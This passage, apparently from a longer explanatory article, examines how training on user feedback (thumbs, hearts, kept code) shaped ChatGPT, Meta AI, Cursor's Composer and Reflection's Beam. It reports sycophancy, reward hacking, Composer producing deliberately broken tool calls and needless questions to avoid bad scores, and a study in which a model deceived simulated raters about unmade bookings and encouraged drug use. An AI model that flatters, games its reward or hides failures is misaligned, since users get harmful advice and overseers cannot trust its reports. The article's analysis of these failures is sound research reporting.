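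This was a serious gap because OpenAI had already identified the problem. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, it had instructed them not to flatter users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was still working on tests for sycophancy, while its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did have safety tests that could stop a launch, but these mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a person asking for encouragement would not have triggered them.

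OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The company's engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. In the business-plan example, replacing the candid answer with the flattering one raises the user score from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers the main score from 0.8 to 0.6. An A/B test that recorded only users' approval would show a large improvement.

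Adding participants would not have corrected this bias. The company could instead have asked trained reviewers to compare the old and new models' answers to the same questions, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The reviewers would have needed instructions to judge accuracy and candour separately from friendliness.

The last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", came closest to catching the problem. In it, experienced staff talk to each new model. According to OpenAI, some of them said the update felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

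The Times describes a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, OpenAI released the model because the measurements looked good.

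OpenAI had less evidence in favour of HH than it seemed to have. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy and the A/B test was biased towards it, so the testers' doubts were the only useful evidence the company had about sycophancy. The decision to release HH still had some logic, because testers' impressions are subjective and a company that delayed every model a few employees disliked would release few models.

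### How users exposed the problem anyway

Users had liked HH in the A/B test, yet complaints from the public helped get it withdrawn in two days. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This may partly explain the complaints, since compliments that are pleasant at first can become tiresome. But many people objected almost as soon as they got the update.

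Another likely reason is that they could compare ChatGPT's answers. A person rating a single answer sees one compliment, which might be sincere, but people reading X and Reddit could see ChatGPT praising almost everyone. Some users began to test how far it would go. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes a user who asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. A screenshot of such an exchange shows the fault far more clearly than a change in the average rating does.

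The people who complained may also have differed from those in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not have been typical. OpenAI was monitoring early use, user feedback and internal signals, but it has not said which of these led it to withdraw the model, or whether thumbs-down clicks rose.

Complaints were much less effective against the slower drift toward flattery that came before. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and programming than older versions.

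Earlier signs of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were unlikely to click thumbs down. A company that waits for users to flag bad answers is likely to miss flattery that pleases them, including answers that harm only a few susceptible users.

### The promise to block launches over behaviour

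OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. The May 2 post listed hallucination (stating false information as fact), deception, reliability and personality. OpenAI committed to blocking a model because of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results looked good. Under this rule, the doubts about HH could have delayed it. But OpenAI did not say how serious such doubts would have to be, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever makes the decision.

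The company also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its offline and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback.

### Feedback and sycophancy after the rollback

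OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured ChatGPT's long-term usefulness. OpenAI did not explain what had changed or whether it still used thumbs ratings as a reward. It said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them. Return rates alone would not have prevented the April mistake, because HH had also done well on them.

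A more specific change came three days later with GPT-5. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the business-plan example with w = 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.10, so any flattery penalty above 0.10 would make the candid answer win again.

On OpenAI's offline test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Counting sycophantic answers in A/B tests is a major improvement over measuring only what users liked. But OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and testing. If it did, the model could have learned forms of flattery that neither the training nor the tests would detect.

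Some users disliked the change and said GPT-5 felt colder. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but quickly restored it for paying customers after protests. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, some to save the model and one demanding that Altman be retired instead. Altman had said in October that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was harming others. Relying on long-term satisfaction is therefore an imperfect remedy for sycophancy, because people can stay attached to a flattering model for many months.

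OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep pursuing approval. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* (2025) that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December, and interprets this as a decision to pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase could also mean using the signals more carefully, but Schechner and colleagues link it to the same choices between pairs of answers that had made GPT-4o popular, so OpenAI evidently still wanted to learn from what users preferred.

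OpenAI later traced another problem to a single reward signal. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, an investigation found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

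Engineers then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The words had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction about goblins to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool.

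That reward was for a playful style and did not come from thumbs ratings, but the same method could have helped in 2025. OpenAI could have paired candid and flattering answers to the same questions and checked which answer each reward signal scored higher. It has not published such an analysis for the April update.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also using flags in a way that does not reward flattery. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, again reports a test built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A separate model with web access checks the new answers, so pleasing users does not improve the score. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's.

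OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), said the new model would offer a useful correction when agreeing would not help. But the system card has no section on sycophancy, so it does not directly measure this improvement.

OpenAI also had conflicting evidence about the safety of the same release. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with safety policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and promised to investigate the difference after launch. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a good result with users than to a warning from another test. This time it had looked for harmful answers instead of relying on users' approval, which is much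 better evidence. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's use, so a trial has to be very large to detect a modest increase in bad answers.

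## Meta AI: training a chatbot to earn heart reactions

Meta has also trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on users' approval, using heart reactions instead of thumbs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained these versions to earn more hearts and tested them on real users. A user gives a heart by pressing and holding one of the chatbot's messages and selecting the emoji. The researchers hoped to learn what ordinary people want, because paid annotators may have different priorities.

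### Why Meta chose hearts over thumbs

The researchers wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared the ratings people gave on their first day with whether those people were still active between days 8 and 14. They adjusted for how many prompts each person had sent and how often they had generated images.

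| Rating on the first day | Change in the odds of returning when its share rises by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If half of a group would return anyway, raising the odds by 8% raises that share to about 52%. Ten percentage points is also a very large change, because only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. For someone who received ten messages on the first day, a ten-point change means one heart.

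This correlation does not show that hearts measure how much the chatbot helps people. People who give hearts may be fonder of the chatbot, or lonelier, and would have come back whatever it wrote. Even a chatbot that makes people return may be giving them bad advice. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people were randomly assigned to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again, but were 10% less willing to repair the conflict.

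### Learning from one heart in a thousand messages

Only about 0.1% of answers got a heart, so a reward model that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time but useless for training. Han and colleagues therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% of the answers had hearts, each with up to ten turns of the earlier conversation. They used these examples to train a model with 8 billion weights to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. Its estimates were far too high because hearts were about 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, but they could still be used to rank answers.

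In pairs where only one answer had received a heart, the reward model scored that answer higher about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may have come from recognising the type of conversation, because hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

The other 900,000 answers counted as negative, although most of their readers had expressed no opinion. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of this type of problem, points out that an unmarked example may be truly negative or may be a positive one that nobody marked. For hearts, the difference can be written as

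chance of a heart = chance that the user likes the answer × chance that a user who likes it clicks.

Counting answers without a heart as negative would do little harm if people who liked an answer were equally likely to click the heart whatever the answer was about. Every estimate of how many people liked an answer would be too low by the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same. But the marked examples are often the more obvious positives, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. Suppose 90% of people like a correct answer about tax, and one in 2,000 of them clicks the heart. Suppose also that 60% like a warm farewell, and one in 200 of them clicks. The farewell is then almost seven times as likely to get a heart, although fewer people liked it.

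Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the chatbot will not usually respond to a tax question with a farewell. But a cheerful closing line can decide which of two tax answers scores higher, while accuracy has little effect. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful only for tone and style.

The reward model also learned to score some justified refusals as bad answers, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly. The team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

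The researchers also tested whether a reward model can learn from ratings of single answers, since developers usually train on pairs of answers to the same prompt. When they split up the pairs in a public dataset, accuracy fell by only about 3%. But a person had judged each rejected answer in that dataset to be the worse of two, so the result does not show that a missing heart can be treated as a dislike.

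### Three rewards and their weights

Two other reward models learned from paid annotators, one about helpfulness and one about safety. To combine the three, Han and colleagues adapted a method called Mixture of Judges, which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, had developed at Meta for training with conflicting goals. Each reward had its own prompts:

- helpfulness: instructions and reasoning problems from annotators and users
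- safety: requests designed to provoke harmful answers
- hearts: ordinary prompts from users.

For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers. The reward model chose the best, and training made the chatbot more likely to write answers like it. A penalty discouraged the chatbot from moving too far from the original model. Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts.

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Hearts as a share of the total |
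|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23% |

In the earlier business-plan example, both reward models scored the same answer. When each model scores answers to a separate set of prompts, a charming but unhelpful reply to an everyday message can earn a high heart score without the helpfulness model scoring it. Helpfulness training on other prompts then has to counteract the habit of giving such replies indirectly.

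### What happened when users tried the three versions

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of this A/B test with scores from Meta's internal tests.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average chance of a heart, as predicted by the reward model | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
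| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Han and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version's gain and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and a few people who give many hearts can shift the total. The aggressive version's 28% gain is too large for this problem to explain, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain might not be.

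The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Meta had trained the helpfulness model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one an annotator would prefer. If the published averages use the same scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

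The moderate version's safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Both changes could result from a reward that discourages refusals in general. But the differences are small, and it is hard to rule out chance without knowing the number of test prompts.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to return. The A/B test could have shown whether a chatbot that gets more hearts makes people return more often, but they report no result for this. If their earlier correlation is a guide, raising hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

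### "Bye! Sending love!"

The aggressive version often tried to end conversations for no reason. In one of Meta's sample conversations, a user greeted a heart-trained version, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned the association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been pleasant. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. These questions can be annoying, but a chatbot that asks fewer of them may miss what the user needs.

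*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar failure. A reward model came to favour apologies, and the model being trained exploited this until training broke down.

The goodbyes account for little of the 28% increase in hearts, though. If a message with "bye" was still twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of these messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. Some users may have wanted a warmer chatbot, while others may have been responding to flattery. Han and colleagues did not report a sycophancy test that could separate the two.

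### Did rebalancing the rewards solve the problem?

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they address reward hacking by carefully balancing hearts against the other goals. They later call a complete solution an open problem, and their results support this more cautious view.

The researchers base their case for balancing on the moderate version, which kept most of the baseline's helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes. But it gained only about a third as many extra hearts as the aggressive version, while adding about three-fifths as many extra messages with "bye". It also had the same increase in safety violations and the same drop in follow-up questions as the aggressive version. Giving the reward model a lower weight reduces its influence on the chatbot but does not correct which responses it scores highly.

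Choosing the right weight also depends on noticing the damage. The word "bye" is easy to count, but a warm answer that is subtly wrong is much harder to spot, and the researchers say their manual inspection misses finer changes.

As a stronger remedy, they suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the answer a high score. This could allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but discourage one in reply to a greeting. The remedy would be limited by how well the helpfulness model recognises bad answers.

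### Why a good prediction can fail after training

Before training for hearts, the team checked how well the reward model could predict them. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared each version's average reward-model score with its results in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Han and colleagues concluded that they could predict whether any new model would earn more or fewer hearts.

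That conclusion goes too far, because Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts. Their answers varied for other reasons, and the reward model's mistakes could largely cancel out in the averages. Training for hearts makes the mistakes matter more. If the reward model greatly overrates one answer in 100, and training keeps the best-scoring of every four answers, almost every overrated answer is kept and the chatbot learns to write more like it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly warns that comparing average scores misses errors among the highest-scoring answers, which have more influence on training.

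*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this change. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the true goal, and it must correlate with that goal in the behaviour of some starting model. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a model that does worse on the true goal than the starting model did. In one example, a traffic simulation uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when self-driving cars train to maximise average speed.

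Whether Meta's chatbot fits this definition depends on the true goal. If Meta wanted hearts, the training worked. The reward model predicted that the two heart-trained versions would earn about 18% and 33% more hearts, and users gave 9.7% and 28% more. It ranked the versions correctly, and its overestimates are small enough that they could be due to chance. If Meta wanted helpful answers, both versions did worse than the baseline, at least by the helpfulness model's scores. Meta could not have foreseen this from the 0.95 correlation, which measured only how well the reward model predicted hearts.

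Stronger training can do much more damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its reward rose. By the end, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. One partial remedy is to update the reward model as the answers change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model periodically, with more weight on examples typical of the current model's output, improved results in summarisation and chat.

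Another Meta team later saw a reward model's predictions fail in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. The team then treated any rate above 65% as a warning sign.

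Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs ratings and whether the user would continue the conversation. They found these models unsuitable as direct rewards, partly because of problems that Han and colleagues had also encountered. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. They also tended to skip clarifying questions and rate the final answer, so the predictions favoured wordy answers over questions. Since some uses attract far more positive ratings than others, a model could score well by recognising a romantic role-play without judging the reply. The team kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and used them to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

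## Cursor: retraining a coding assistant every few hours on what users do

Meta's reward models learned from reactions to older versions of its chatbots, and predictions based on old reactions can become less reliable as training changes the answers. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, deals with this by collecting new reactions after every small update. Its programming agent, Composer, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. By March 2026, Cursor was retraining Composer on users' behaviour and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

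### The five-hour loop

Composer learns most of its skills in simulated coding projects, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. For this reason, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a further stage of training with real users. It works as follows:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer, and the editor records how users respond to its work.
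2. Software turns these interactions, which contain billions of tokens, into reward signals.
3. The team uses these signals to update the model's weights.
4. The team tests the new version for signs that it has become worse. One test is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The feedback is mostly implicit. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses in A/B tests. The first is how much of the agent's code is still in the project after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply to judge whether they are satisfied. They probably are if they move on to the next feature, and probably aren't if they paste in an error report.

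Fast retraining matters because the method works best with reactions to the version being trained. Suppose version 1 writes edits of 50 or 100 lines, and users keep the shorter ones more often. Training on this data makes edits shorter. If the team kept reusing it, each update would shorten them further, even after they were too short to do the job. Version 1 never wrote a ten-line edit, so its data can't show that users dislike them. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes such overshooting more likely. Even with new data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of interactions.

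### When a suggestion is worth making

Cursor first used rapid retraining for Tab, its autocomplete system, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the system also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach this. Let the reward be a for an accepted suggestion, −b for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

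ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b.

This is better than silence when it is above zero, which means

p > b/(a + b).

The team's example uses a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, so the threshold is 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15 and is worth showing. One with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, and raising b to 0.75 would move it to 50%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

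The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 suggestions and rejected 70, they would now accept about 30 and reject 49. Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a real improvement for autocomplete because a programmer loses very little when no suggestion appears.

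### What the A/B test of Composer measured

Cursor also reported gains from an A/B test of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before the response | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. For example, if 10% of users' messages had expressed dissatisfaction before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%. Small gains could add up over many updates, but Jackson and colleagues do not say how many updates the test covered, how many people took part or how uncertain the figures are.

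The measures are also close to what the training seems to reward, a weakness they share with OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT. Tab's results show that a success rate can also rise because a model attempts less. If Composer stopped making the hardest edits, a larger share of its remaining edits would stay in the code, so Cursor also has to track how often Composer makes edits.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

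Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward.

Training probably encouraged broken calls because Cursor discarded those examples, and the failures it kept all involved valid calls. Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Valid attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so broken calls become more likely even though nothing rewards them directly.

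Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the broken calls. An alert like the one Heule and Katz describe, which warns engineers when a model's tool errors rise well above their usual rate, could have revealed the pattern. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

Other missing data can cause similar trouble. One earlier study found that leaving out attempts that exceed the maximum length made a model's output grow too quickly. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor saw no benefit in small trials from leaving these attempts out, and kept them in.

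Composer also learned to avoid a bad score by putting off risky edits and asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and the team changed the reward function to stabilise that share.

The arithmetic from Tab helps explain this. A question had much the same effect as silence, so with Tab's example rewards, Composer would ask whenever its chance of success was below 25%. But a person who has requested an edit loses time answering a needless question. If each needless question had a penalty of c, editing would be the better choice when

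p > (b − c)/(a + b).

With c = 0.15, the threshold would fall from 25% to 10%. Jackson and colleagues have not published the new reward function. They want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a fixed penalty on every question would be a mistake.

Tests before release can miss this behaviour if they cover only the opposite fault. Cursor's tests for Composer 2 include one that checks whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question. A model that avoided editing would do well on this test, so the developer also needs to test the model on clear requests that it should respond to by editing immediately.

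### Needless questions from simulated users

Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, had a similar problem with a different cause. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a "teacher" model, which Beam later learned to imitate. Some training tasks involved customer service or personal assistance, with simulated users who did not always give all the details at first. The teacher had to ask follow-up questions to succeed at some of these tasks, and it then started asking unnecessary ones in other conversations.

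Composer's questions had helped it avoid a penalty, whereas the teacher's had earned rewards in one setting, and the habit had spread to others. Reflection added two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection set the strength of each penalty based on how often human labels confirmed the fault, then multiplied the original reward by the resulting factors. To use invented numbers, a grader that halved the reward would reduce it from 0.8 to 0.4. The teacher asked fewer needless questions afterwards, although Reflection gives no figures.

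Reflection also deliberately rewarded inaction, to train the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacked a fact. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so attempting an answer earned more on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. An earlier version also scored how confident the answer sounded, and the model learned to exploit that score through its wording.

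Composer learned to ask needless questions while working with real people, so simulated users are not the only source of this problem. Both companies had to check the model's behaviour separately from its reward. For general conversation, Reflection collected new human judgements of its latest versions every two weeks, and it considers these judgements its main defence against reward hacking.

### Which faults real users would notice

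Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that such exploits are "harder for the model to get away with". Cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, but users who are trying to get work done will object to it.

Cursor's experience with simulations gives this some support. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognises that an environment is fake and tries tricks to raise its reward. Cursor also encountered unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2.

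But users can prevent reward hacking only if they notice the fault and their reaction affects the reward. When Composer made broken tool calls, users could probably tell that it had not done the task, but their reactions did not affect the reward because Cursor had thrown those examples away.

Code that fails to run is the easiest fault for users to catch, because they see an error within minutes, and they usually complain. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, soon enough for the next update.

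Security flaws are much harder to notice because the program can still work in ordinary use. A function that imports documents might handle normal files correctly but let an attacker's file overwrite other data. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, without mentioning security. The models wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but no model's code was both working and secure for more than 25.1%. Every model therefore wrote working but unsafe code for at least 48% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues chose tasks where security was difficult, so such code is probably less common in everyday programming.

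Programmers often miss such flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions, in which only two participants caught security problems the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code would let anyone change another person's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further risks. An earlier experiment, summarised in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

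A reward for code that stays in the project could therefore favour unsafe code. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code with sessions where the user wrote more of it.

| Who wrote the saved code | Agent's code that users kept | Security warnings per 1,000 lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and user together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Almost entirely the agent | 65.0% | 0.47 |

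Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions that produced three times as many security warnings per line. The two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of projects, and the warnings come from an automatic scanner that can be wrong. But Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may have kept more code partly because they examined it less. If so, the amount of code users keep (the first column) is a poor measure of its quality.

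Code with poor maintainability works today but is hard to understand or change later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. In the first month, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The projects adopted Cursor before it began retraining Composer on users' behaviour, so the study does not measure the effect of that training. It does show that programmers can accept code whose problems appear months later, far too late to influence a five-hour training loop.

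Waiting longer to see whether code survives would help only partly. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked code written by AI agents and by people in 215 projects. The lines that someone later changed had lasted a median of about 40 days. Only about 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes, and many of the others were improvements or new features. So a change is weak evidence that the original code was faulty, and code that survives may still have flaws nobody has found.

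Cursor could catch these faults with checks that don't depend on users noticing them. The additional tests it names for Composer 2 include one for code quality but none for security. A security scanner could provide another reward signal, although the model might learn to satisfy the scanner without making the code safer. Cursor would then need a different check before release, such as having specialists try to break into a sample of the programs. Reviewers could also return to some projects after several months to see how hard the code was to change. Without such checks, a model could even learn to hide failures from users.

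## An experiment with simulated users: models that learn to manipulate raters

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and it learned to hide its failures from them. It reported bookings it had not made, and it encouraged drug use when a user seemed likely to approve. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could study what a model can learn from approval alone without putting anyone at risk.

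This was an early demonstration on a small model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights and had already had safety training. Current chatbots are far more capable, so the results are better evidence about the effects of the reward than about how today's products behave.

### How the ratings became training

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talked with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
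2. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini for one setting where Llama was not realistic enough.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They discarded the rest.
4. They trained the model on these examples and started again with the new version.

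The researchers had to convert scores into thumbs because the simulated users were bad at rating only occasionally, as real people do.

For the training itself they used KTO, the method mentioned earlier that learns from thumbs ratings of single answers. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, give a loss that works out, for a single rated answer, as

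loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)).

- f is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference copy, usually the model before training. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
- z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives to the same prompt. Subtracting it shows whether this answer has gained more than the model's typical answer.
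- β sets how strongly the loss responds to that difference. Williams and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5.

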